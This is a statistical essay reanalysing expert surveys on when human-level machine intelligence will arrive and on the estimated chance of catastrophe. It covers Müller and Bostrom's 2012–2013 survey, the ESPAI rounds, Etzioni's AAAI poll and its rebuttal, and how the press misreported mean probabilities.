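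Every method that combines whole curves needs a way to draw a curve through three points. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters and so can match two points exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski found that some of the fits were bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. This happened because the fitting method treated an error of a few percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones of his own design that pass through all three points. The combined forecast hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits had been acceptable.

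| ESPAI 2023 question and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski prefers the version in the last row. (His 50% date in the second row is 2110, where Grace and colleagues had published 2116.) Most of the difference between 2047 and 2073 comes from including the question about occupations. When he kept the two questions apart, his method gave almost the same 50% dates as the original method. The choice between mean and median matters mainly for the early and late parts of the forecast, and he had very low confidence that the median was better.

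If Müller and Bostrom's data behaved like the ESPAI data, averaging probabilities would have left their 50% date of 2040 roughly where it was, which is mildly reassuring, but would have made the 10% date earlier and the 90% date later. It would also have let them include everyone, since a person who thinks HLMI impossible can count as 0% in every year. Gamma curves could not have covered everyone, because they always climb towards 100%. If someone ticks "never" for 90%, the curve fitted to their answers has to level off below 90%.

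Adamczewski was much more confident about showing the range of opinion. In his version, the middle half of the experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 at between 1% and 60%. He advises against reducing a survey to the year for a 50% chance, and suggests quoting the years for 20% and 80% instead. Müller and Bostrom's published results allow something similar, with 2022 as the year for a 10% chance and 2075 for 90%. But these dates mostly reflect how unsure a typical respondent was, not how much respondents disagreed with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each made up about half of the total variation in its panel's forecasts.

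The 2040 figure is best compared with figures from later surveys that were calculated in the same way. For the 2016 ESPAI survey, that is the plain median of the fixed-probability answers, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives as 2057. The 2061 figure for the same survey is less suitable because it comes from averaging fitted curves over both forms of the question.

### The missing raw data

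Anyone with the individual answers could replace the estimates above with exact figures. They could, in a few minutes, put the "never" answers at the end of the list, find the quartiles, count only once anyone who belonged to two groups, or average the probabilities.

Müller and Bostrom promised these data in their chapter. In July 2014 they told visitors to the public version of the form that the expert and public results were on the PT-AI website's page about the polls. In 2026 that page contains only a reference to the chapter. Neither a public copy of the numerical answers nor any results from the public version seem to have survived.

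The comments are still online, but few contain a date. Hiroshi Yamakawa of Fujitsu Laboratories expected HLMI between 2017 and 2025. Marios Daoutis thought that research might reach the necessary level in 50 to 100 years if its organisation and funding improved. Roman Yampolskiy wrote that the date was irrelevant and could be 20 or 500 years away. These comments show some of the range of opinion, but they are not enough to recalculate a median.

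Adamczewski found that the earlier analysis of the ESPAI data depended on running pieces of code by hand in an unrecorded order, so he rewrote it and published the new code with the survey data. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which announced his report, invites anyone to run their own analysis. For the 2012–2013 survey, a researcher would have to ask Müller and Bostrom whether they still have the data file. The PT-AI site lists Müller as its academic contact.

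## Estimating the chance of a bad outcome

Müller and Bostrom published the mean probability that each group gave to each of the five long-run outcomes of HLMI.

| Mean probability (%) | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | On balance bad | *Both bad outcomes* | More or less neutral | On balance good | Extremely good | *Both good outcomes* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 18 | 17 | 35 | 23 | 24 | 17 | 41 |
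| AGI | 24 | 12 | 36 | 12 | 25 | 28 | 53 |
| EETN | 6 | 13 | 19 | 20 | 30 | 31 | 61 |
| TOP100 | 8 | 13 | 21 | 19 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| All | 18 | 13 | 31 | 17 | 28 | 24 | 52 |

(The two columns in italics are sums of the published figures. The five outcomes don't add up to exactly 100% for the PT-AI and AGI groups because of rounding.)

All four groups thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one, though the difference was small in the PT-AI group. Their estimates for an outcome that is bad on balance were similar, between 12% and 17%. They disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, which the AGI group put at 24% and the EETN group at 6%.

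### What a mean of 18% says about the experts

The 18% for "extremely bad" is the average probability that respondents gave to that outcome. Some press reports later wrongly described it as the share of experts who expect an existential catastrophe. If every respondent had answered 18%, the average would also be 18%, but all of them would think a catastrophe unlikely.

Suppose ten people give a catastrophe these probabilities: 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 7%, 10%, 60% and 90%. The mean is 18% and the median is 5%. Without the two highest estimates, the mean would be under 4%. If the highest estimate were 100% instead of 90%, the mean would rise to 19% but the median would stay at 5%.

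The published means limit how many respondents can have thought a catastrophe at least as likely as not. The mean across all respondents was 18%, so at most about 36% of them can have given a catastrophe a chance of 50% or more. A larger share would have raised the mean above 18% even if everyone else had answered zero. In the TOP100 group, where the mean was 8%, the limit is four of the 29 respondents. By the same reasoning, the pooled median can't have been above about 36%, but it could have been as low as zero.

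Later surveys suggest that the median was well below that limit. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) shows every researcher's answer to a nearly identical question in the 2022 ESPAI survey. The mean for "extremely bad" was 14% and the median 5%. Nearly half of the respondents gave that outcome a chance of at least 10%, and 9% gave it at least 50%. The answers from that 9% accounted for at least 4.5 of the 14 percentage points in the mean. In the later surveys that published both figures, the mean was between 1.8 and 3.5 times the median. If the 2012–2013 answers were similarly distributed, the median corresponding to the 18% mean was between 5% and 10%.

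The mean is the better summary for a reader who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right and wants a single probability to act on, because it counts the worried minority in proportion to how worried they are. The median is better for learning what a typical expert thinks, but Müller and Bostrom gave only the mean, so their report doesn't show how worried the typical respondent was.

### Reweighting the groups

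The pooled result gives the AGI group the most weight. The rounded group figures are enough to work out what other weights would have given, because means, unlike medians, can be combined. For "extremely bad", the calculation with equal weight per response is

(43 × 18 + 72 × 24 + 26 × 6 + 29 × 8) / 170 = 2,890 / 170 = 17%.

The published figure is 18%. Rounding could explain the difference only if all four group figures had been rounded down by almost half a point. Perhaps a few people skipped the question, which would have changed the weights slightly.

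| How the groups are combined | Extremely bad | Both bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Published result | 18% | 31% |
| Equal weight per response, from the rounded table | 17% | 31% |
| Equal weight per group | 14% | 28% |
| Groups weighted by the number of people invited | 12% | 25% |
| Without the AGI group | 12% | 27% |
| EETN and TOP100 only | 7% | 20% |

The AGI group contributed 1,728 of the 2,890 points in the calculation, or 60% of the total probability respondents gave to a catastrophe. The AGI and PT-AI groups together contributed 87%. The two groups that Müller and Bostrom had not found through a conference put the chance of a catastrophe at 7%, well under half the published figure. They put the chance of either bad outcome at one in five, compared with "about one in three" in the abstract.

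The choice of sample mattered more for the risk than for the dates. Using only the EETN and TOP100 groups would move the median date for an even chance of HLMI from 2040 to 2050, making the wait from 2012 about a third longer, but it would lower the probability of a catastrophe by almost 60%. Only the AGI group stood apart on the dates, as the PT-AI group's median of 2048 was close to those of EETN and TOP100. On the risk, the PT-AI group's estimate was closer to the AGI group's. These two conference groups gave the higher risk figures and supplied 68% of the responses.

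### Why the conference groups gave higher figures

Müller and Bostrom described this split as one between "theoretical" groups (PT-AI and AGI) and "technical" groups (EETN and TOP100). But "theoretical" doesn't fit their own account of the AGI group, which gave the highest probability of catastrophe. They say the vast majority of its participants do technical work. A more obvious link between the PT-AI and AGI groups is that their members had attended conferences Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted.

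The AGI group's higher figure is unlikely to be due to chance. The chapter gives no standard deviations for this question, but because every answer is between 0% and 100%, a group with mean *m* can't have a standard deviation above √(*m*(100 − *m*)). That limit is about 43 points for the AGI group and 26 for the EETN and TOP100 groups combined. Even at these limits, the 17-point difference between their means is about 2.8 standard errors. The 11-point difference between the PT-AI group and the technical groups is less certain, because it is only 1.6 standard errors when the standard deviations are at their limits.

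One possible reason for the gap is that worried people go to meetings about risk, such as AGI-Impacts. But the people who registered only for that meeting can't account for the gap, because there were just seven of them among the 111 people in the AGI group. Even if all seven replied and put the chance of a catastrophe at 100%, the mean for the other 65 respondents would still be about 16%, more than twice that of the technical groups.

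A broader kind of self-selection is more plausible. People who choose to work on general intelligence may think that HLMI would change the world greatly, for better or worse. The AGI group put 52% on the two extreme outcomes together and only 12% on a neutral one, while the TOP100 group put 28% on the extremes. The AGI group's median of 90% for superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI also fits this explanation, since someone who expects machines to far surpass human ability has reason to expect extreme results. But this doesn't explain the PT-AI group's answers. Its median for superintelligence was 60%, close to the EETN group's 55%, yet it thought a catastrophe was three times as likely.

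The conference participants may also have thought longer about the question. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9% for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. On the question with five outcomes, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% for both groups. Another table in the same paper shows a much larger difference, but its percentages are hard to reconcile with those for the whole sample. Even the four-point difference in medians is smaller than the gap between the AGI and EETN groups, though medians and means aren't strictly comparable. Grace and colleagues also point out that people may think more about the subject because it already worries them.

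The hosts may have influenced the answers. Respondents at the Oxford meetings had heard Bostrom speak on controlling a superintelligence about ten days before they received the questionnaire, and some may have been persuaded or wanted to be polite. But the PT-AI group answered more than a year after their conference and still put the chance of a catastrophe at 18%, so a fresh impression can't be the whole explanation. Merely knowing what the surveyors thought also had little effect. The invitation to the most cited authors included the title of Bostrom's book, which contains the word "Dangers", and they put the chance at 8%.

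Differences in response rates don't seem to explain the gap either. If worried people had been more likely to reply, they should have raised the risk estimates most in the groups with the lowest response rates. But those groups, EETN and TOP100, gave the lowest estimates. Seniority is another possible explanation, since the most cited authors were older than most academics. In 2023, 48% of researchers with at least 20 years in their field gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. That difference is modest, and among researchers with more than 10,000 citations the share was 56%.

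The published figures are therefore evidence against explanations based on chance, the seven people who registered only for AGI-Impacts, or a higher response rate among worried people. They can't distinguish between the effects of broader self-selection, longer thought about the subject and the hosts' influence, because all three probably applied to both conference groups and to few people in the other two. The individual answers would have helped a little, by showing whether the people in each group who rated their own expertise higher also gave higher estimates of risk.

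A better design could separate these causes. A surveyor could send the questionnaire to a random half of a conference's registered participants before the meeting and to the rest afterwards, then compare the answers to measure the meeting's effect. Within each half, a random half of the invitations could come from an organisation that the participants don't associate with the subject. If the people who answered that organisation before the meeting still estimated a higher risk than other researchers did, the reason would have to be who came to the conference and what they already thought.

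### What respondents counted as bad

The comments in PT-AI's collection suggest that respondents could agree about the future and still divide their 100% differently. David Davenport thought superior machines would probably replace humanity, unless it wiped itself out first. He considered this replacement "probably a good thing", an evolutionary step like the one from Neanderthals to modern humans. Most people would call it an existential catastrophe. Bill Hibbard thought the main problem was a small group using AI to dominate everyone else, rather than extinction. Someone with that fear could reasonably choose either of the two bad outcomes, depending on how permanent the domination would be.

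Richard Sutton objected that the question assumed a single "impact on humanity", although people differ about what is good, and that it didn't say what to compare the outcome with. The missing comparison matters for respondents who see great dangers in a world without HLMI. Stephen Muggleton, for example, wrote that humanity faces many long-term threats to its existence and needs all the intelligence it can engineer to meet them. Someone with this view could think HLMI risky and still call its overall impact good, because they believe extinction is more likely without it.

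Others thought the answer depended on decisions nobody had yet made. Tijn van der Zant, who builds software for robots, expected machines developed from military projects to be much less likely to benefit humanity than those developed from household robots. He would have preferred a question about which research makes a good outcome more likely. Respondents who thought this way were partly forecasting political decisions when they gave their percentages. The collection doesn't record which group each person belonged to, so we can't tell whether such differences contributed to the gap between the groups.

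### Later answers to nearly the same question

Zhang and colleagues in 2019 and the ESPAI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 also asked people to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI. Their questions were almost the same as in 2012, apart from the definition of HLMI and the examples of extreme outcomes.

| Survey | On balance bad: mean | Extremely bad: mean | Extremely bad: median |
|---|---|---|---|
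| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | 13% | 18% | not published |
| Müller and Bostrom, EETN and TOP100 | 13% | 7% | not published |
| ESPAI 2016 | – | – | 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 16% | 7% | 2% |
| ESPAI 2022 | 17% | 14% | 5% |
| ESPAI 2023 | – | 9% | 5% |

The 18% from 2012–2013 is a mean and the 5% from 2023 is a median, so comparing them exaggerates the fall in experts' concern. The 2023 mean was 9%, half the earlier figure. Much of that difference is probably due to the sample, because the later surveys went to researchers who had published at mainstream machine-learning venues. The closest match for them in 2012–2013 is the pair of technical groups, whose mean was 7%. The later means of 7%, 14% and 9% show no decline from that figure. They may show an increase, although the 2012–2013 figure rests on only 55 responses and could be off by several points.

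The two bad outcomes totalled 31% in 2022, coincidentally the same as in Müller and Bostrom's pooled result. The researchers surveyed in 2022 put slightly more on "on balance bad" than on "extremely bad", while the respondents of 2012–2013 did the reverse. The total for Müller and Bostrom's technical groups was only 20%, and the 2019 total was 23%.

The surveys can also be compared on all five outcomes, which Zhang and colleagues scored from +2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad and weighted by probability. They report an expected value of 0.59 for 2019 and 0.52 for the 2016 ESPAI survey, both between neutral (0) and good on balance (+1). On the same scale, the group means from 2012–2013 give 0.67 for EETN, 0.51 for TOP100, 0.21 for AGI and 0.05 for PT-AI. Again, the technical groups (EETN and TOP100) are closer to the later samples than the conference groups are, though the match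 may be less exact than it seems because one caption in the 2019 paper calls the 0.59 a median. The scale is also a poor measure of how much the outcomes matter, since an existential catastrophe counts as only twice as bad as an outcome slightly worse than neutral.

The ESPAI median for "extremely bad" was 5% in all three rounds, which makes opinion look more stable than it was. According to AI Impacts, the share of respondents who gave this outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The median didn't move because many people choose 5%, so answers on either side can change a good deal without affecting it. In 2023, 58% of respondents answered 5% or more and 38% answered 10% or more, so about one in five answered at least 5% but less than 10%.

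Another drawback of medians is that they can't be added. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives medians of 10%, 20%, 15% and 10% for the first four outcomes. With the 5% for "extremely bad", they add up to 60%. The medians in the 2019 survey add up to 75%. To find the median probability of any bad outcome, a surveyor has to add each person's two answers for bad outcomes and then take the median of the totals.

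The later surveys also show that many individual respondents were unsure whether the outcome would be good or bad. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. In 2019, however, 11% of respondents put 100% on the two good outcomes, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may be overconfidence.

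### How the format changes estimates of extinction

Answers about catastrophe depend partly on how the question is asked. In 2023, 38% of ESPAI respondents gave at least 10% to "extremely bad" when they divided 100% among five outcomes. When the researchers asked directly about human extinction or a similar loss of power, between 41% and 51% gave at least 10%. Extremely bad outcomes include extinction and other disasters, so they should have received the higher probabilities. One possible reason they didn't is that people dividing 100% among five outcomes have to consider the other four, while people answering a single question think mainly about the disaster it describes. The direct questions also didn't ask people to assume HLMI, and leaving out that assumption should, if anything, have lowered their answers.

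The effect was much larger among the college graduates in an experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite. The graduates' estimates with and without example odds differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. If people answered 5% without the examples, for instance, an answer six orders of magnitude lower would be one in 20 million. Choosing different experts, or the median instead of the mean, changes the result of Müller and Bostrom's survey far less.

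Without examples, someone who thinks an event very unlikely may write 1% or 5% because these look like small numbers. The 2012 form encouraged this by using whole percentages. Rounding up from a tiny risk to 1% adds less than one point to a mean, so it can't have produced the 18% mean, but it could matter a lot for a median of 2% or 5%.

Nobody has run the same experiment on AI researchers. Grace and colleagues think the researchers' knowledge of AI and training in mathematics may make them less susceptible to the effect. They add that the researchers who had thought most about the risks of AI, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave higher estimates, whereas the examples lowered the graduates' estimates. But these researchers, like the conference groups, may have been worried to begin with.

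In 2022 Karger and colleagues asked several groups for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among general experts on existential risk. These are medians for a narrower event with a deadline, so they should be compared with the 2% and 5% from the later surveys rather than with the 18%. The superforecasters' figure may be lower because they are better at handling small probabilities, or because they know too little about AI to see the danger.

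A surveyor could measure how the format affects experts' answers by showing the example odds to only a random half of them. The form should also let people write odds such as 1 in 10,000, so that they can give very low estimates.

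## How the results were reported and disputed

Most readers probably first saw the survey's figures in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which came out two years before the full survey chapter. Bostrom spent about three pages on them at the end of the book's opening chapter. He printed the median dates for each group and for the pooled sample, and all fifteen match those in the survey chapter. He also warned that the samples were small and might not represent experts in general.

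In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expands HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence" instead of the survey's "high-level machine intelligence". He and Müller had kept the notion of human-level intelligence out of the questionnaire. The definition is the same, so the figures still apply, but readers of the book may picture a machine with a human-like mind rather than one that can do most jobs, as the questionnaire described.

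For the later questions, the book gives results only for the most cited authors (the TOP100 group) and the pooled sample. It puts the chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI at 50% for the TOP100 group and 75% for the pooled sample, but omits the AGI group's 90%, which had pulled the pooled figure up.

Bostrom charted the long-run outcomes using "renormalized" medians, scaled so that the five added up to 100%. In the 2022 ESPAI survey, the medians added up to only 60%, so the same scaling would turn the 5% for "extremely bad" into 8%. Bostrom's chart therefore shows neither the typical respondent's answers nor the means in the chapter. An endnote gives the mean for "extremely bad" as 7.6% among the most cited authors and 17.2% in the pooled sample, while the chapter gives 8% and 18%. The group figures average 17%, so the chapter's 18% is probably about a point too high.

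### Where Bostrom disagreed with the respondents

Bostrom thought the medians put too little probability on late dates. A 90% chance of HLMI by 2075 leaves only 10% for all later dates and for "never". He thought 10% was too low, even if the date were 2100. In another endnote he pointed to research showing that forecasters tend to be overconfident, and recommended wider ranges to correct for this.

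In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom objected that the survey's 90% date was too early. It was too early partly because he and Müller had left out the "never" answers, an omission the book doesn't mention.

On the other two questions, he thought it more likely than the respondents did that superintelligence would follow soon after HLMI and that the outcome would be extremely good or extremely bad.

Bostrom drew only what he called a "weak conclusion" from the survey, that it may be reasonable to give HLMI a sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later. He added that outcomes as bad as human extinction might also have a significant chance, and that the topic was at least "worth a closer look". He kept this passage, and his remark about late dates, in the 2016 paperback.

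### Copying errors

AI Impacts credits the figures on its summary page to Bostrom's book, which helps to explain the page's two errors. The page puts the pooled dates in the row for the most cited authors. A misprint in the book can't have caused this, because the first impression already had the right years. The page also lists a 43% response rate for PT-AI, probably because Bostrom gives the rate in an endnote as "43 out of 88", which is easy to misread as a percentage.

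The mistake about the dates matters more, because this table would falsely reassure anyone who suspected, as Walsh did, that including the AGI conference had made the predicted date earlier.

The wrong dates also appear in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a September 2014 online guide to the book, and in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*, which has the correct 49% for PT-AI. Because these pages agree on the dates, a reader who compares them may think the dates are confirmed. Readers can verify the dates only in the chapter or the book.

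### Averages reported as numbers of people

Journalists made a more serious mistake with the risk figures. A typical headline, from the security company Sophos's news site Naked Security, was *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an ‘existential threat’*. It treats 18%, the mean probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome, as the share of experts who expected one. Müller and Bostrom didn't ask respondents whether they believed a catastrophe would happen.

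The writer then allowed for the people who hadn't replied, arguing that even if all of them had expected a good outcome, one in twenty prominent researchers would still expect the end of humanity. The arithmetic is sound, but it gives an average probability, not a share of researchers. If every non-respondent had put the chance of catastrophe at zero, the average across everyone invited would be 31% of 18%, or 5.6%, and this could be true without any of them expecting a catastrophe.

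The article contains two other slips that are common in reports of surveys. It gives the number of experts surveyed as 550, which is the number Müller and Bostrom invited, not the number who answered. It also says AI will reach human ability "between 2040 and 2075", which treats the dates for a 50% chance and a 90% chance as the ends of a forecast range. By the pooled medians, the chance that HLMI arrives between those years is only 40%.

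The writer did repeat Müller and Bostrom's warnings about bias and about treating the results as predictions. But the chapter made the misreading easy. The percentages in its table of research approaches are shares of respondents, while those in its table of outcomes are average probabilities, and only a line below the table identifies them as means. In their conclusions, Müller and Bostrom wrote that "the experts say the probability is 31%", as though the experts had agreed on a number. "On average, respondents gave a probability of 31%" would have been clearer.

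### One group reported as "the experts"

The NZ Herald wrote that Bostrom's book contained the best predictions of the AI research community, and described the pooled figures as the combined results of four surveys, including a survey of the most cited scientists. This made the pooled date appear to have the backing of those scientists, whose own date was ten years later. The Herald also counted everyone who had registered for a philosophy conference in Thessaloniki as an AI researcher.

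Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, used only the results for the most cited authors in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He correctly reported that they gave, on average, a probability of 8% to an existential catastrophe and 40% to an outcome that is good on balance. This choice of group is to his credit, because he was worried about AI and could have quoted the pooled figure of 18% for catastrophe.

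Muehlhauser identified the group in one sentence but then called its members simply "AI scientists", so a reader would not guess that there were 29 of them. He also wrote that they expected superintelligence within a few decades of HLMI, although their median probability for 30 years was exactly 50%. Readers of his article would conclude that experts put the chance of catastrophe at 8%, while readers of the chapter's abstract would remember a one-in-three chance of a bad outcome, though both figures come from the same survey. Reports of the survey should therefore give the group, the number of replies and the exact outcome along with any percentage.

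### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, published "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" in *MIT Technology Review*. He complained that Bostrom relied mainly on opinion surveys for data on when human-level AI would arrive, and he offered a poll of his own.

According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent the poll to 193 of its Fellows in March 2016 on Etzioni's behalf. The anonymous poll cited Bostrom's book for its definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Its only question was "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows answered.

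| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and concluded that more than 92% of the Fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon, so experts did not regard it as a threat. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, also treated the Fellows as representing the whole field, presenting the poll as what experts in AI thought of Bostrom's predictions. AI Impacts begins its account by attributing the 67% to the 193 Fellows polled, but the figure was 54 of the 80 who replied. Those 54 people were 28% of the Fellows polled.

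The poll sampled established researchers better than the 2012–2013 survey did. AAAI elects Fellows for sustained contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years, so Walsh's objection to including people who had registered for a conference on AGI doesn't apply. The request also came from a professional society, whereas many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had been their guests. But more than half of the Fellows didn't answer, and because the question named Bostrom, those who disliked his claims may have used it to vote against them.

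The answers contain very little information. Two thirds fell into one category with no upper limit, so the median date is almost entirely open. The form also gave Fellows no way to express uncertainty. For example, a Fellow might have seen a 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years, a 50% chance of it coming later and a 10% chance of it never coming. The best answer would then have been "in more than 25 years". If all 80 Fellows had held this view, the poll would have shown nobody expecting superintelligence within 25 years, even though they all considered it a serious possibility.

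Müller and Bostrom asked each person for three dates, which avoids both problems. Etzioni could have avoided them with a poll almost as short as his own by asking for the probability of superintelligence by 2040 and by 2100.

### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had taken part in Etzioni's poll.

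Dafoe and Russell's best point is that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. He inferred how dangerous the Fellows thought superintelligence was from when they expected it to arrive. The inference fails for Russell himself, who had ticked "more than 25 years" and was worried. By the same logic, they observed, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change if most of these are more than 25 years away. Russell's case shows that the answer can't stand in for a view on risk, though it doesn't show how many of the other 53 people who chose it shared his concern.

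Dafoe and Russell also argued that the poll was "entirely consistent" with the earlier survey. More than half of the 2012–2013 respondents had put even a 50% chance of HLMI over 25 years away, so one would expect most people to place superintelligence, a more demanding milestone, further off still. The straight-line method that gave the pooled sample a 51% chance of superintelligence by 2070 supports this. For 2041, 25 years after Etzioni's poll, it gives about 16%, and only about 7% for the most cited authors. Someone with either view would have ticked "in more than 25 years" or "never". (That 7% resembles the 7.5% of Fellows who expected superintelligence within 25 years, but only by coincidence, since one is a probability and the other a share of people.)

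Etzioni's poll was consistent with the survey, but its categories were so broad that almost any set of opinions would fit them, apart from a widespread belief that superintelligence was close. The 25% who answered "never" have no counterpart in the earlier survey, because Müller and Bostrom asked only whether superintelligence would follow within 2 or 30 years of HLMI. The poll therefore did not refute the survey, contrary to what Etzioni believed, and did little to confirm it. Dafoe and Russell joked that he could equally have written that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable, but that headline would also have been misleading, since a person can expect something without thinking it inevitable.

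Dafoe and Russell went back to the 2012–2013 data to show that experts did see a threat. They reported that more than half of the most cited authors who responded had given at least a 15% chance to the two bad outcomes combined, a figure that isn't in Müller and Bostrom's chapter. The group's mean for the two outcomes was 21%, which a few very worried people could have produced by themselves. Dafoe and Russell's figure rules this out, because it means that the median respondent gave at least 15%.

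Dafoe and Russell's majority is weaker evidence of an existential threat. In this group, "on balance bad" made up 13 of the 21 percentage points, and a respondent who put 15% on that outcome and nothing on catastrophe would count towards the majority. "More than half" could also be as few as 15 people, out of the 100 whom Müller and Bostrom had invited. Dafoe and Russell don't explain why they chose 15% as the threshold. It may be the highest round number that most of the group reached. Still, these 15 or more people had answered a question about harm, which none of Etzioni's 80 respondents had.

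### Etzioni's response

The magazine printed a short response from Etzioni, dated 2 November 2016, below the reply. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He listed two further points of agreement: scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data, and the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work. He described his poll as "unique data on this topic" and left the remaining differences to be settled over time. He did not address the objection that his question had been about dates, not danger.

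In an interview with Inverse, he called malevolent AI a reasonable thing to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more. His view was much closer to Bostrom's than the title of his article suggests. They disagreed mainly about whether such a distant danger calls for work now, and neither man had asked his respondents that.

### How much the case for concern depended on the survey

Dafoe and Russell thought Etzioni had attacked something that Bostrom's argument didn't need. In the preface to his book, Bostrom writes that it is "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough in AI is near, or that anyone can predict its date with precision. He gives his reasons for expecting danger in later chapters, on the goals a superintelligence might have and why people might be unable to control it. These arguments don't use the survey. If every respondent had put the risk at zero, there would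 have been good reason to look for a mistake in the arguments, but someone would still have had to find it.

Etzioni was right that the timing matters, though. If superintelligence were certain to be 500 years away, there would be little reason to work on controlling it today. Muehlhauser and Bostrom both expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to, but Muehlhauser explains that they wanted to begin anyway because they thought making such machines safe would probably take several decades of research. On this view, a fair chance that HLMI will arrive before the safety research is finished is reason enough to start, whatever the date for an even chance. The survey is some evidence that experts thought there was such a chance. Etzioni's poll would have been a strong reply if it had shown that most Fellows meant centuries by "more than 25 years", but its categories could not show this.

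The chapter relies on the survey more than the book does, because Müller and Bostrom argue there that the experts' opinions are reason enough to study superintelligence. They also make a more modest argument that does not depend on the experts. They know of no compelling reason why progress in AI should stop or why superintelligent systems should be good for humanity, so they conclude that people should investigate. This is a fair reason for some research, but it does not establish how much is needed or how soon, and the same argument would support studying many remote dangers. Experts' probabilities can help to decide which of those dangers deserve attention first, provided that readers know which experts gave them.

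## Comparing the survey with earlier and later ones

Others had asked AI researchers for a date for human-level AI before Müller and Bostrom, who phrased their questions with four earlier polls in mind and reprinted results from all four. Later surveys have mostly reached larger samples and asked about a more demanding event. The headline date for a 50% chance rose from 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey to 2061, stayed at about 2060 for six years, and then fell to 2047. Differences in who answered and how the surveyors defined the event explain much of the rise to 2061 but little of the fall to 2047.

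### The polls before 2012

Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972 and published the results in *Nature* the next year. He asked how many years it would take to reach "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". In Müller and Bostrom's reprint, nobody answered 5 years, 1% answered 10, 17% answered 20, 19% answered 50 and 25% answered more than 50. These add up to only 62%. Perhaps they are numbers of people, in which case 62 of the 67 answered. That would explain the 17, which can't be a percentage of 67 people, since 11 of them are 16% and 12 are 18%. But Michie printed a graph, so someone may have misread a point on it. His article is the better source for quoting the shares.

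On either reading, the median reported answer is 50 years, or about 2022. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that most people answered 50 years or more, although they describe the respondents as participants in a lecture series in London. Michie's survey came at a bad time for AI. Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, and James Lighthill's critical report on the field followed in 1973. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial.

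In 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the summer workshop that gave the field its name. All the living participants of that workshop came, along with graduate students on US defence funding and a few theoreticians. Over three days the organisers put 39 multiple-choice questions to the audience, who voted with wireless devices. Müller attended, and although the organisers never published the votes, they gave them to him and Bostrom for the chapter.

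One question was about when machines would first simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 50 (41%) chose "more than 50 years", 50 (41%) chose "never", and 23 (19%) expected it within 50 years.

The same audience was more hopeful about when people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. On that question, 49% chose 50 years or less, including five people who thought the knowledge already existed, and only 21% chose "never". On a third question, about the architecture of the brain, 14% chose "never". The number of votes varied between 89 and 123, so the voters were not exactly the same people each time. Even so, many of those who ruled out a simulation of "every" aspect of intelligence were probably objecting to the word "every".

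Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel polled 21 participants at AGI-09, the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. Respondents filled in a paper form under their own names. Nobody knows the response rate. The respondents gave AI an even chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045.

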